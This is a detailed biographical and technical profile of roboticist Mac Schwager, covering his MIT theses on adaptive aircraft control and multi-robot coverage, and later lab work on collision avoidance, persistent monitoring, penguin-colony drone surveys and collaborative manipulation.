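# Mac Schwager: a career in robotics, from MIT to Stanford's Multi-Robot Systems Lab

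## Who is Mac Schwager, and what did he learn to do at MIT?

Mac Schwager is a roboticist and control engineer who directs the Multi-Robot Systems Lab at Stanford University, where he is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics. A multi-robot system is a group of robots that coordinate on a shared task, usually without a central computer controlling them. In distributed, or decentralized, control, each robot decides how to move using its own measurements and what nearby robots transmit to it. In *About Me*, Schwager lists his interests as coordination, estimation and learning in groups of robots and animals, and his doctoral thesis includes a mathematical model of a herd of cows.

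Schwager trained as a mechanical engineer and worked for two years at Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, before graduate school. His Stanford faculty profile, *Mac Schwager*, gives the dates.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2000 | BS, mechanical engineering, Stanford |
| 2000–2002 | Automation engineer, Applied Materials |
| 2005 | MS, mechanical engineering, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
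| 2009 | PhD, mechanical engineering, MIT |
| 2009–2012 | Postdoctoral researcher, MIT (to 2011) and University of Pennsylvania (from 2010) |
| 2012–2015 | Assistant professor, Boston University |
| 2015–2021 | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Since 2021 | Associate professor, Stanford (by courtesy also in computer science) |

At MIT, Schwager wrote two theses involving adaptive control, each under a different supervisor. The first was about a single damaged aircraft and the second about groups of robots.

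### The master's thesis: controllers that retune themselves

Engineers normally design an autopilot around a mathematical model of the aircraft and choose its parameters in advance, perhaps with a different set for each flight condition. An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while running, to cope with a system or environment not fully known beforehand. If an elevator jams, for example, the model is no longer accurate, but a controller that adjusts itself might keep the aircraft flying.

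In *Towards Verifiable Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Applications*, Schwager (2005) asked why adaptive controllers had not been adopted in machines whose failure can kill people. His supervisor was Anuradha Annaswamy, a senior research scientist at MIT. The obstacle they addressed was verification, which means showing by proof or exact computation that a system meets a stated specification. The standard methods for aircraft assume that the control system is linear, at least near each operating point. An adaptive controller multiplies changing parameters by the changing state of the aircraft, so the combined system is nonlinear and those methods no longer apply. Designers had no simple way to calculate whether the controller would drive an actuator faster than it can move or shake the airframe at a harmful frequency, so they relied on simulation and trial and error. As a warning, Schwager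 cites in one sentence the fatal crash of NASA's X-15 rocket plane in November 1967, which he attributes to adaptive flight control of unproven stability.

His first tool replaces the nonlinear system with a linear one. He starts from a common scheme in which the designer specifies a reference model, an ideal aircraft that responds to the pilot as the real one should, and the controller adjusts its parameters according to the difference between the two. He proved that under a constant pilot command, the equations for this difference converge to a linear system. Half of that system's modes never decay or grow, so he dropped them and called the remainder the Reduced Linear Asymptotic System. A designer can tune this smaller system with textbook methods and apply the settings to the adaptive controller.

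He tested this against a US military specification for pitching motion, which requires a damping ratio between 0.35 and 1.35 and a natural frequency between 0.653 and 8.39 radians per second. The stand-in had a damping ratio of 0.518 and a natural frequency of 4.95 on a simplified pitch model, and 0.492 and 1.48 on a full nonlinear simulation of a large transport aircraft. In both cases, a severe simulated failure destabilized the ordinary controller while the adaptive one kept tracking. The theorem does not establish how soon the real system starts to behave like the stand-in. Schwager looked for a bound on that time, which a certifying authority would probably want, but did not find one.

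The second tool deals with saturation. An elevator can move only so far, and when the controller commands more, the aircraft falls short of the reference model. The adaptation law then adjusts the parameters as if they had caused the shortfall, which pushes them further off and can lead to instability. Annaswamy and a colleague had already addressed this for systems with one input by estimating the part of the error that saturation causes and subtracting it before adapting. Schwager extended the method to systems with several inputs. He proved that all signals stay bounded if the system starts within a certain region, or from any starting state if the system is stable without control.

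He then used the saturation method in a controller for a simulated transport aircraft with ten actuators: four engines and pairs of elevators, ailerons and rudders. In each run, the pilot commanded two aggressive manoeuvres and something broke at six seconds.

- With the left elevator locked at 20% of its upward travel, a fixed controller quickly lost performance. The adaptive one followed the reference model again after about two seconds, using the ailerons to cancel the roll that the lopsided elevators produced.
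- With the left aileron locked at 40% of its downward travel, the adaptive controller moved the elevators in opposite directions to help roll the aircraft.
- With the left outboard engine dead, it held the aircraft straight with the rudders.
- With the left elevator locked at full upward travel, the remaining actuators hit their limits, and the saturation method gave closer tracking with less control activity.

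The method is attractive because nobody had programmed these substitutions for each failure. But the four runs used a linear model of the aircraft at one speed and altitude. The model was stable without any controller, so the last run was a mild test of a method meant mainly to prevent instability.

### The doctoral thesis: one cost function for many tasks

For his doctorate he moved to the group of Daniela Rus, a roboticist at MIT. In his thesis, *A Gradient Optimization Approach to Adaptive Multi-Robot Control* (Schwager, 2009), he still used adaptive control, but the unknown was now the robots' environment instead of the aircraft itself. He credits Rus with teaching him how to sense a good problem. He also credits Jean-Jacques Slotine, an MIT specialist in nonlinear control, with advice on the difficult analysis, and says the mathematics "certainly bears his mark". In 2008, a year before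 he finished, he won a best paper award at the Conference on the Simulation of Adaptive Behavior and was a best paper finalist at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation.

Schwager derived from one formula three group tasks that researchers had mostly treated as separate problems: coverage, consensus and herding. Coverage means moving robots so that their sensors together watch an area as well as possible. In consensus, neighbouring robots exchange information so that the whole group converges on one value or position. Herding keeps robots together without letting them collide.

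He first narrowed the problem by assuming identical robots that move at whatever velocity the controller sets. The task must be expressible as a cost function that depends only on the robots' positions, which rules out instructions such as "explore area A for an hour, then return" and any task where the route matters. The model ignores network delays, bandwidth limits and lost messages. He defends these simplifications by pointing to the hardware trials, where the controllers worked despite such faults in real networks.

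His starting point was a coverage method by Jorge Cortés and colleagues, which divides the area into Voronoi cells. A robot's Voronoi cell is the part of the area that lies closer to it than to any other robot. Each robot looks after its own cell, so at every point only the nearest robot counts. Schwager generalized this to the cost

H = ∫ g(f(p₁, q), …, f(pₙ, q)) φ(q) dq,

where the integral runs over all points q of the area. Here pᵢ is the position of robot i, and f(pᵢ, q) is the cost of sensing point q from there, typically half the squared distance. The function φ(q) states how important the point is; for robots cleaning up an oil spill it could be the concentration of oil. The new ingredient is g, the mixing function, which combines the costs of several robots at one point:

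g = (f₁ᵃ + f₂ᵃ + … + fₙᵃ)^(1/a).

It has a single free parameter, a. If two robots sense a point at costs 1 and 4, then with a = 1 the costs add to 5. With a = −1 the result is 1/(1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8, slightly better than the nearer robot could do alone. As a goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the Voronoi case, where the combined cost is 1, the smaller of the two, and the second robot contributes nothing.

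The choice of a therefore reflects an assumption about the task. If robots must drive to an event and deal with it, only the first to arrive matters and the Voronoi limit is appropriate. If they observe from a distance, two sensors should do better than one. The case a = −1 has an exact statistical interpretation. When each f is the variance of a noisy measurement of a target's position, g is the variance of the pooled measurement, and the robots position themselves to minimize its expected value. Setting a = 1 produces herding if φ puts all the importance at the robots' own positions and f attracts at long range and repels at short range. Schwager also writes that mixing lowers the cost for every a below 1, but his formula gives that result only for negative a. At a = 0.5, for example, costs of 1 and 4 combine to 9.

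### Rolling downhill, and why coverage is hard

The controller follows almost mechanically from the cost function H. Each robot computes how H would change if it moved a little, then moves in the direction that lowers H fastest, a method called gradient descent. In the Voronoi case, the calculation becomes very simple because the terms for the shifting borders between cells cancel, and each robot heads for the centroid of its own cell, weighted by importance. For example, two robots on a line of length 1, with every point equally important, can settle at ¼ and ¾.

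The general controller can require more communication than the Voronoi rule, under which a robot needs only the positions of the robots in adjoining cells. For other values of a, each robot strictly needs the position of every robot in the group. Schwager suggests two approximations that use only nearby robots but does not prove that they are stable, so "distributed" describes the general method more loosely than it describes the Voronoi rule.

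Gradient descent stops at the bottom of whatever valley it starts in. If the cost is convex (bowl-shaped, so that the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph), every valley floor is a global optimum. A convex cost would therefore be useful for controlling robots, but Schwager proved that it is impossible to design one for coverage. Because the robots are interchangeable, swapping two of them leaves the cost unchanged. For two robots on the line, the arrangements (¼, ¾) and (¾, ¼) are equally good. If the cost were convex, the point halfway between them, with both robots at ½, would be no worse. Its cost is four times as high, so the Voronoi cost is not convex.

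His theorem generalizes the argument. If a cost function is convex, has a minimum and stays the same when robots swap positions, then at least one of its best arrangements puts every robot in the same place. If it is strictly convex, that is the only best arrangement. With a = 1 and a squared-distance cost, both robots on the line go to ½. Any task that robots cannot do by all standing in one spot therefore needs a nonconvex cost function, for which gradient descent in general guarantees only a local optimum, a limit Schwager accepted for his own controllers.

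### Learning where to go

The robots described so far need the importance map φ in advance, as most earlier Voronoi controllers did. The thesis removes that requirement with the adaptive methods he had used on aircraft. Each robot carries an estimate of the map, built as a weighted sum of fixed bumps spread over the area. It measures φ at its own position and adjusts the weights to fit its measurements, while driving towards the centroid computed from its current estimate.

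A robot that learns while it moves could keep reacting to its own errors and never settle. To rule this out, Schwager adds the true sensing cost to a measure of the error in every robot's weights and shows that the total never rises. The total also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. From this he deduces that each robot ends at its estimated centroid, and that its map becomes correct at the points along its path where it collected data. If the path is varied enough, the map becomes correct everywhere and the estimated centroid is the true one.

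He then added consensus on the weights rather than the positions. Neighbouring robots keep pulling their weights towards each other's, so every measurement spreads through the network. With consensus, the robots' paths only have to be varied enough as a group. In a simulation with 20 robots and two peaks of importance, the robots reached the true centroids with consensus but not without it. Consensus requires more radio traffic. With nine bumps and a flat area, each robot broadcasts eleven numbers per step instead of two.

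The proof assumes that some choice of weights reproduces the real map exactly. Schwager concedes that no real environment will satisfy this assumption, and he relied on simulations and robot experiments to show what happens when it fails.

### Sixteen robots, three quadrotors and a herd

The learning controller ran on 16 SwarmBots, small wheeled robots, in a square 2.44 metres across. Each robot computed on its own 40 MHz processor and located its neighbours by infrared, but an overhead camera supplied its absolute position. In the first trial, the researchers fed the robots readings from an invented map with two peaks so they could check the results against it. The robots gathered around both peaks. Their average distance from the true centroids fell to a steady level, and the error in their weights shrank.

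For the second trial, the team put two office lamps at one corner and let the robots measure the light themselves. The robots crowded towards the lamps while still covering the rest of the floor. Their maps never agreed completely, because the light sensors were noisy and differently calibrated. Nobody had measured the true distribution of light, so although the robots behaved plausibly, the evidence for accuracy comes from the first trial.

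The second platform was a group of three quadrotors with modelled downward-facing cameras, an idea he developed further in a later article on camera networks. The measure of how poorly a camera sees a point is the area of ground that one pixel covers. Where two views overlap, the pixels add up, so a patch that one camera sees at 1 square centimetre per pixel and another at 4 has a combined figure of 0.8. This is the same a = −1 rule, here derived from optics. The resulting controller pulls each quadrotor up to see more ground and down to see it in finer detail, and pushes it away from robots whose views overlap its own.

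In each run, three quadrotors spread out over a white polygon 3.7 metres wide. The experimenters removed one by hand, and later a second, to simulate failures. The value of the cost function jumped each time, then fell as the remaining robots rearranged themselves. Nineteen of the 20 runs succeeded. In the other, two quadrotors collided, which Schwager attributes to a faulty gyroscope. A motion-capture system gave the robots their positions throughout, which they would not have outdoors.

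In his work with cattle, Schwager recorded motion and looked for the forces that would explain it, rather than choosing a function to minimize and deriving the motion from it. One purpose was virtual fencing, in which devices worn by the animals replace physical fences and give cues to any that stray. His team strapped one-kilogram boxes with GPS receivers to the heads of free-ranging cattle in a 466-hectare paddock in New Mexico, three cows in February 2007 and ten in July. In the model, each cow has inertia and is subject to a force from every other cow, a force that depends on its location in the paddock, and random noise. He fitted the model by least squares to about an hour of foraging from each trial, with one position per second.

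The fitted forces suggested that Cows 1 and 3 were drawn to each other while Cow 2 kept apart, and that Cow 2 was less aloof in the larger herd. Schwager treats this as a hypothesis for animal scientists, since the season and weather had also changed. To check the model, he tested whether its remaining errors looked like pure noise. If they had, about 90% of the test values should have fallen inside a set band. The shares ran from 66% to 91% for the three cows and from 60% to 87% for the ten. He calls the errors approximately white noise, which slightly overstates how well they fit that description.

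He also fitted and tested the model on the same stretches of track, arguing that leaving out single points would hide the correlations in time that he wanted to capture. Testing it on a separate, later stretch would have avoided that problem and been a harder test. In simulation, three robots driven by the fitted model moved along the paddock's fence lines. The model contained no fences, but the robots followed them because it had been fitted to the tracks of cows that had walked beside them.

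## What did he do between MIT and Stanford?

Schwager spent the three years after his doctorate as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. Bio-X, Stanford's interdisciplinary bioscience institute, describes this as a single joint post. *Persistent Monitoring of Changing Environments*, which he wrote with Smith and Rus, shows that the two appointments overlapped. It gives his address as MIT's computer science laboratory and also lists an affiliation with GRASP, Penn's robotics laboratory.

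Neither Penn nor Stanford names his host at GRASP on its pages about him. It was most likely Vijay Kumar, a roboticist there whom Schwager had thanked in his doctoral thesis. Schwager co-wrote *Time Scales and Stability in Networked Multi-Robot Systems* with Kumar, Rus and Nathan Michael. The paper was a finalist for best conference paper at the 2011 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Shanghai. It was one of three finalists from the GRASP Lab, and another of the three, by Daniel Mellinger and Kumar, won the prize.

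### Cameras that turn

In *Eyes in the Sky* (2011), Schwager, Julian and colleagues extended the thesis work on downward-facing cameras to cameras that can also pan and tilt. They kept the thesis's measure, the ground area per pixel. A camera pointing straight down covers a rectangle of ground, with every point at roughly the same distance. When it tilts, the rectangle stretches into a trapezoid, and the far side gets fewer pixels per square metre than the near side. They therefore replaced the camera's height in the formula with its distance from each point. They then worked out how the cost function changes with each of the camera's three position coordinates and three angles.

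This allows mixed groups with almost no extra theory. A camera on a wall can change only its angles, while a drone with a rigidly mounted camera can change its position and heading. Each follows only the parts of the gradient it can act on, and the group still settles at a local optimum. In one simulation, four cameras in the upper corners of a square room started out pointing straight down, then turned until each covered a different patch of floor with some overlap.

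The method also included an imaginary old photograph of the area, which it treated as one more camera. Suppose one pixel of the photograph covers 100 square centimetres. Ground that no drone sees then gets a penalty of 100 instead of infinity, and ground that a drone sees at 1 square centimetre per pixel gets a penalty of 1/(1/1 + 1/100), or about 0.99. A coarser photograph increases the penalty for leaving gaps.

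Each robot needs the positions only of robots whose views overlap its own. A routing scheme carries this information when two such robots have no direct radio link. If the network splits, each group of robots tries to cover the whole area without accounting for the other groups.

Schwager and colleagues flew three quadrotors indoors and five outdoors, in a total of 30 trials. Robots tend to move apart when their views overlap, but the team states that this does not guarantee they will avoid each other, and that a practical system would need a separate collision-avoidance controller. The trials did not use one, and their only collision was apparently the one Schwager had already reported in his thesis.

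### Learning from lost robots

In the thesis experiments, the robots had to recover when one of them was lost by accident. In *A Multi-robot Control Policy for Information Gathering in the Presence of Unknown Hazards* (2011), Schwager, Dames and colleagues used such losses as evidence of where hazards were. Their robots search for targets in an area where a hazard at an unknown position can disable them. The model divides the map into cells and assigns each a probability of containing a target and a probability of containing a hazard.

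Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why a robot's failure is informative. Suppose a cell has a 10% chance of being hazardous, and a robot that enters it fails half the time if it is hazardous but only 1% of the time, from ordinary breakdown, if it is safe. If the robot survives, the probability of a hazard falls to about 5%. If it goes silent, the probability rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%, and the remaining robots can plan around the danger even though none of their sensors has detected it.

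The robots decide where to go using mutual information, which measures how much they can expect their next measurements to reduce their uncertainty about the targets. They move in the direction that increases it fastest. A disabled robot sends no measurements, so the expected information from a cell that is probably dangerous is lower than from a safe one. Robots following this rule therefore move towards unexplored ground and away from suspected hazards, without the designer having to add a separate penalty for losing one. The drawback is that a robot has value only as a source of measurements, which suits cheap drones better than expensive ones. In *A decentralized control policy for adaptive information gathering in hazardous environments* (2012), Dames, Schwager and colleagues developed the approach for noisy sensors and an unknown number of targets.

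### Boston University and the CAREER award

In 2012 Schwager became an assistant professor at Boston University, in the mechanical engineering department and the systems engineering division. His group there was already called the Multi-robot Systems Lab, the name it would carry at Stanford. Its home page from July 2013 lists adversaries, environmental hazards and persistent monitoring among its subjects. The lab's roster, *People*, lists seven doctoral students: Xiaodong Lan, Dingjiang Zhou, Alyssa Pierson, Austin Jones, Kevin Leahy, Zijian Wang and Eric Cristofalo.

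In 2014 the US National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, its grant for promising junior faculty. Dwortzan (2014) reported in *Engineering Profs Awarded $1.5 Million* that three Boston University engineers won the award that year and would together receive more than $1.5 million over five years, but did not give Schwager's share.

In this project, Schwager wanted groups of robots to influence processes such as forest fires, oil spills and agricultural pests, as well as observe them. He planned to test his methods with quadrotors in the laboratory and outdoors. In the coverage work, an oil spill was represented by a map of how important each place was, which the robots might have to learn but did not alter. Robots that clean up oil or douse flames change the map as they work, and one that always goes to the worst spot may let the fire spread elsewhere. The award also included a plan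 for him to take quadrotors into classrooms to demonstrate feedback control.

### Monitoring without end

The most decorated paper from the Boston years, *Rapidly Exploring Random Cycles* (Lan and Schwager, 2016), is about how robots should travel to keep track of something that varies in both space and time. The Multi-robot Systems Lab's project page gives the example of an underwater glider measuring ocean temperature. The glider can be in only one place at a time, so its measurements from everywhere else go out of date.

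The robots update their estimate with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines noisy measurements of the quantity with a model of how it changes. The filter also produces a matrix describing how uncertain the estimate is. For a known linear model, this matrix depends on where and when the robots measure but not on the readings, so a planner can compare routes before launch.

Lan and Schwager adapted rapidly exploring random trees, a family of planners that scatter random points over a map, link them into a branching tree and return a path from a start to a goal. A monitoring robot has no final goal, so the new algorithm searches for a closed loop that the robot can repeat indefinitely. It scores each loop by the largest eigenvalue of the uncertainty matrix over an unlimited future. This eigenvalue is the variance of the most uncertain pattern in the field, so a loop cannot score well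 by measuring one region closely and neglecting another.

A simple example shows why loops make sense. Suppose the variance at each of two places grows by 1 per time step and a visit resets it to zero. If a robot stays at one place, the variance at the other grows without limit. If it alternates between them, neither variance exceeds 2.

*Planning periodic persistent monitoring trajectories for sensing robots in Gaussian Random Fields* (2013), a conference paper, presented the approach for a single robot while Schwager was in Boston. The 2016 article, which also covers several robots planning together, won the annual King-Sun Fu Memorial Best Paper Award of *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*. Schwager dates the prize to 2016, but the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society lists it under 2017, probably because the society presents the award the year after publication.

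### Waiting at the edge of a no-fly zone

Pierson was a best conference paper finalist at ICRA in 2016, according to the Multi-robot Systems Lab, whose announcement doesn't give the paper's title. Her paper at that conference was on pursuit, a project the lab had described on its Boston University website in April 2015. *Cooperative Multi-Quadrotor Pursuit of an Evader in an Environment with No-Fly Zones* (Pierson, Ataei and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of police drones following a suspect who runs into a building. The drones cannot enter and may lose sight of the suspect, so they have to choose where to wait.

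The drones first calculate where the suspect could be. If the suspect entered three seconds ago and runs at no more than 2 metres per second, the region is the part of the building within 6 metres of the entry point. The drones divide this growing region into Voronoi cells, one for each drone, and find the centroid of each cell. The centroids would be good places to wait, but the drones can't fly inside, so each one goes to the point on the building's edge nearest to its centroid.

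The authors prove that this choice minimizes a cost function based on the squared distance between each drone and the places where the suspect might be. If a drone sits a distance d from its centroid, the function's value rises by d² times the area of its cell, so the nearest permitted point is best. But the proof keeps the cells fixed while the drones move to the edge, and redrawing the cells around the drones' actual positions might give a better arrangement. A suspect can also escape capture by staying inside the building, which the drones end up surrounding.

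Pierson and colleagues tested the method with three small quadrotors chasing a ground robot that a person steered. They kept the quadrotors from colliding by assigning them different altitudes, which is simple but becomes awkward as the group grows.

### Buffered Voronoi cells

*Fast, On-line Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Vehicles Using Buffered Voronoi Cells* (2017), by Zhou, Wang, Saptarshi Bandyopadhyay and Schwager, provided the guarantee that the camera controller had lacked. Schwager was by then at Stanford. Zhou also included the method in his Boston University dissertation, *A control architecture and human interface for agile, reconfigurable micro aerial vehicle formations* (2017), where he used it to let quadrotors switch formations. Neither work shows whether Zhou began developing the method before Schwager left Boston University.

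Each robot repeats the same procedure:

1. It senses the positions of nearby robots relative to its own.
2. It finds the border halfway between itself and each neighbour. These borders enclose its Voronoi cell.
3. It pulls every border inwards by its own radius. As long as its centre stays in this smaller, buffered cell, its whole body stays in the original one.
4. It plans a short path towards its goal inside the buffered cell, follows the beginning of that path, and starts again with new measurements.

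Two robots of radius 0.5 metres might start with their centres 4 metres apart. The border between their cells is 2 metres from each centre, so each robot may advance at most 1.5 metres towards the other. If both advance that far, their centres end up 1 metre apart and their bodies just touch. At the next step the border is 0.5 metres from each centre, so neither may advance. If each had advanced 1 metre instead, their centres would be 2 metres apart and each could then advance another 0.5 metres. Neither robot needs data on the other's speed or planned path, because each stays inside its own cell and the cells do not overlap.

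Zhou and colleagues' method needs only sensed relative positions. This is its main advantage over Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a widely used method in which robots choose safe velocities. Zhou and colleagues write that ORCA also needs relative velocities and requires robots to exchange information over a network. Their method takes about the same amount of computing as ORCA and is considerably faster than methods that repeatedly optimize the robots' whole trajectories.

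The proof assumes single-integrator dynamics, in which a robot can change to any velocity instantly. A real quadrotor has momentum and may coast over the border. The method was extended to such vehicles, and five quadrotors flew in more than 70 trials, but a motion-capture system tracked them, so the flights did not test sensing outdoors.

For the geometry to work, the robots must also start without overlapping, all follow the rule, and draw their borders from the same set of positions. If one robot recalculates while its neighbour is still following an old plan, their cells can overlap. Measurement errors can also cause overlap. If one of the two robots in the example measures the gap as 4.4 metres, it may advance 1.7 metres while the other advances 1.5, leaving their centres 0.8 metres apart and their bodies overlapping. Zhou and colleagues report that the method works well with noisy sensors,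 though in practice the noise would call for a wider buffer. A later paper on Schwager's publication list, *Fast Reciprocal Collision Avoidance Under Measurement Uncertainty* (2019), addresses this uncertainty directly.

Avoiding collisions also doesn't guarantee that robots will reach their goals. Two robots that meet head-on and need to swap places can stop facing each other and stay stuck permanently, unless some other rule sends them around each other.

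### Who moved to Stanford?

Schwager left for Stanford in 2015, and it is unclear from the sources which students went with him. Pierson still gave Boston University as her address at the 2016 conference, and Zhou submitted his dissertation there in 2017. Wang and Cristofalo are the most likely to have moved. Both were on the Boston roster, and the Multi-robot Systems Lab announced Wang's thesis defence after a 2018 award and Cristofalo's after a 2020 award, years after the move. But the lab also congratulated Pierson and Zhou on the same page, and it didn't name the university that awarded any of the four degrees.

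## What has the Multi-Robot Systems Lab done at Stanford, and who has worked there?

Schwager joined Stanford's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 2015, although all three of his degrees are in mechanical engineering. The Multi-Robot Systems Lab's stated purpose is to make groups of robots intelligent enough to work safely and effectively with people and with each other. According to Stanford Bio-X, the intended applications include drones that map disaster sites and find survivors, cars that predict what other road users will do, and robots that assemble products or buildings from a general description.

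He mostly teaches the theory behind this work. For 2025–26, Stanford lists him as teaching feedback control design, robot autonomy and state estimation, which means working out a robot's position and surroundings from noisy measurements. The autonomy course is also listed under computer science, where he holds a courtesy appointment, a secondary affiliation outside his home department. In 2022–23 he taught a course on multi-robot control and distributed optimization, but the listings for the next three years don't include it.

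### Counting penguins with several drones

Through a chance meeting at a wedding in June 2016, Schwager learned that Annie Schmidt, a biologist at Point Blue Conservation Science, wanted a better way to photograph a colony of more than 300,000 nesting pairs of Adélie penguins at Cape Crozier, on Antarctica's Ross Island (Stanford News, *Stanford path-planning algorithm enables autonomous multi-drone aerial surveys of Antarctic penguin colonies*, 2020). Helicopters are expensive and may disturb the birds, and a person steering a single drone needs days to cover the area, while the penguins keep moving.

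Battery life was the main constraint. The drones could fly for 13.5 minutes, and in the first season they had to take off from a camp about 2 kilometres from the colony. At 10 metres per second, the round trip would use 400 of the 810 seconds of flight time. At a slower 5 metres per second over the birds, a drone could then photograph along only about 2 kilometres of route. A conventional survey sweeps back and forth and often ends far from where it began, so the drone wastes more of its battery flying back over ground it has already covered.

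Shah, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Multidrone aerial surveys of penguin colonies in Antarctica*, presented a planner that avoids much of this backtracking. It looks for closed loops, so that each drone leaves the colony where it entered. Shah, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Aerial Multi-Robot Coverage Path Planning*, explain the search in detail. The planner lays a grid over the area, and the drone takes a photograph at each point. For every point and every step of the route there is a variable that is true if the drone is at that point at that step. The variables must satisfy four rules:

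- At each step, the drone is at exactly one point.
- Between steps, it stays where it is or moves to an adjacent point.
- It visits every point at least once.
- It finishes where it started.

A satisfiability solver is a general program for finding true-or-false values that obey a set of logical rules. Here it either finds such a route or proves that none of that length exists. The planner can start with the shortest possible loop, one step per point, and add steps until the solver succeeds. On a square of nine points, for example, the solver fails at nine steps. If the points are coloured like a chessboard, every step changes colour, so a loop needs an even number of steps. The solver succeeds at ten, with a route that passes through one point twice.

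Between November 2019 and February 2020 the team flew 11 surveys of colonies on Ross Island, with up to four drones. At Cape Crozier they covered about 2 square kilometres in about 3 hours, compared with more than 2 days for earlier surveys with one piloted drone. Other published figures differ slightly. Stanford News gives two and a half hours for the new surveys, and The Antarctic Sun's *An Aerial Assessment of Adélie Penguins* gives three days for the old one. The improvement is large by any of these figures, but it can't be attributed to the planner alone, because the team also used more drones and let software fly them. Kunal Shah, the graduate student who led the planning work, told the Antarctic Sun that a human pilot struggles to keep to a grid or a constant altitude.

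The planner was slow because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of grid points. Planning the first season's flights took more than 50 hours, even after the team had divided the main colony into six zones by hand, and a small change to the boundary could require another long run. Shah and colleagues therefore added a step that cuts the grid into tiles, typically of 30 to 50 points, and finds a loop through each. Where two neighbouring loops run side by side, the planner can join them, and it keeps joining loops until the route is as long as a drone's battery allows.

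This brought planning time below 5 minutes in the 2020–21 season, even with a finer grid. The pandemic had cut the field team to two people with two drones. They launched from inside the colony and could not choose their take-off points before they arrived, so quick replanning was useful. However, the joined routes are no longer guaranteed to be the shortest.

The team's comparison with OR-Tools, Google's route-planning software, is a better test of the planning itself than the headline comparison with the piloted drone, and it shows a real but much smaller improvement. With photographs 38 metres apart, as in the first season, the team's best routes needed 90 minutes of total flying, 14% less than the 105 minutes for OR-Tools. At 60 metres the two were practically equal. Shah and colleagues put the saving at 15% in their introduction, slightly more than any of the results they list.

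Grant Ballard of Point Blue said in The Antarctic Sun that people still counted the penguins in the survey photographs by hand, and his team was developing software to do it. Schmidt also valued the images because they record where in the colony each bird nests, so biologists can study how the choice of site affects breeding.

The team has since surveyed California gulls at Mono Lake. It has also surveyed a 2,000-acre ranch north of San Francisco, stitching together more than 16,000 photographs. Field crews sometimes had to recall a drone because the weather changed or someone had forgotten to replace a full memory card, leaving part of its route unflown. *Online Path Repair*, a 2024 paper on Schwager's publication list, is about adapting the remaining routes when a robot fails.

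### Carrying an object of unknown weight

Once the drones had their routes, they could survey the colony almost independently, but robots carrying one object must coordinate because each robot's push affects all the others. Culbertson, Slotine and Schwager (2020), in *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies*, designed a controller for robots rigidly attached to an object that they must move along a given path while turning it to given angles. The robots don't know the object's mass or shape, or where on it they are attached. Slotine is the MIT specialist who had advised Schwager on his doctoral thesis.

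All the robots receive the same measurement of the position, orientation and velocities of one point on the object. One robot can broadcast it, or the robots can average their own readings. Each robot then calculates how hard to push and twist, so control is decentralized, but the team still needs some communication. Zijian Wang and Schwager had earlier developed a method for moving objects across a floor without communication, in which a leader steers and the others respond to the object's motion.

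The controller combines two errors into one quantity,

s = (velocity error) + λ × (position error),

with a similar expression for rotation. Here λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the object is 0.2 metres ahead of its target and λ is 1.5 per second, s is zero when the object is closing the gap at 0.3 metres per second. As long as s stays at zero, the position error shrinks exponentially.

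Each robot estimates the properties of its share of the load, including mass, resistance to turning and, where it matters, friction. It also estimates its own position relative to the measured point. It uses the load estimates to calculate the force and torque that its share of the motion should require, then adds a correction proportional to s. A robot pushing off to one side also twists the object, so it uses its position estimates to cancel that twist. It adjusts both sets of estimates continuously while s is not zero.

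To prove that this works, Culbertson and colleagues define a total V, which adds a measure of the object's tracking error to the squared errors in every robot's estimates. They choose the adjustment rules so that the unknown terms cancel, leaving

dV/dt = −N sᵀKs,

where N is the number of robots and K is a matrix of positive gains. V can never rise, and from this they deduce that s goes to zero. Schwager had used the same kind of argument in his doctoral thesis for robots learning a map. All the signals stay bounded, and the object converges to the desired motion from almost any starting condition. The exception is an object that starts exactly half a turn away from the orientation it should have. The geometry of rotation rules out a guarantee that covers every start.

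The proof does not show that the robots learn the object's true properties. Suppose two robots push a 10-kilogram load in a straight line. If one acts as though its share were 3 kilograms and the other 7, the load moves just as it would if each assumed 5. The robots cannot detect the difference from any motion of the load, so at best their errors average out across the team. These errors do no harm when the robots carry the object, but a single robot's estimate would not be a reliable measure of its weight.

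In the laboratory, six wheeled robots carried an uneven 5.5-kilogram piece of wood, too heavy for any one of them to move, around a figure of eight. All their estimates started at zero. Over 25 trials, the average error took about 45 seconds to fall below the threshold at which adaptation stops, though the robots did not track every turn perfectly. With adaptation switched off, the wood hardly moved. In a simulation of six space robots moving a rocket body, the team disabled three robots after 30 seconds, and the other three brought the body back to its path.

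The theory assumes that every robot can apply whatever force the controller commands. This is awkward because people usually use several robots when one is too weak. Schwager's master's thesis dealt with actuator limits for aircraft, but Culbertson and colleagues leave them as an open problem for teams of robots.

### Racing drones and a robot made of tubes

In racing, the robots have opposing goals and do not share their plans. *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica, Falanga and colleagues, 2018) was a collaboration between Schwager's group, Davide Scaramuzza's at the University of Zurich and Eduardo Montijano of the University of Zaragoza. Their planner approximates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither player can do better by changing only its own plan. It works out the best route for one drone given the other's expected route,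 then the other's best reply, and keeps alternating, 20 times a second on ordinary hardware. It also estimates how each drone's movements restrict the other's. Because the pursuer must avoid a collision, the drone in front can hold its lead by moving sideways to block the pursuer, a tactic nobody had to program separately.

In simulated races, the faster drone always started behind. Against an opponent that predicted its rival would fly straight on, a slower drone using the planner kept its lead in the vast majority of races, but a faster drone using it overtook in only about 30%. Spica and colleagues explain that the planner assumed its opponent was equally sophisticated, so it took wide detours to avoid blocking moves that the opponent never made. They also flew two real quadrotors, but the track was too small for overtaking, so the evidence about winning comes from simulation.

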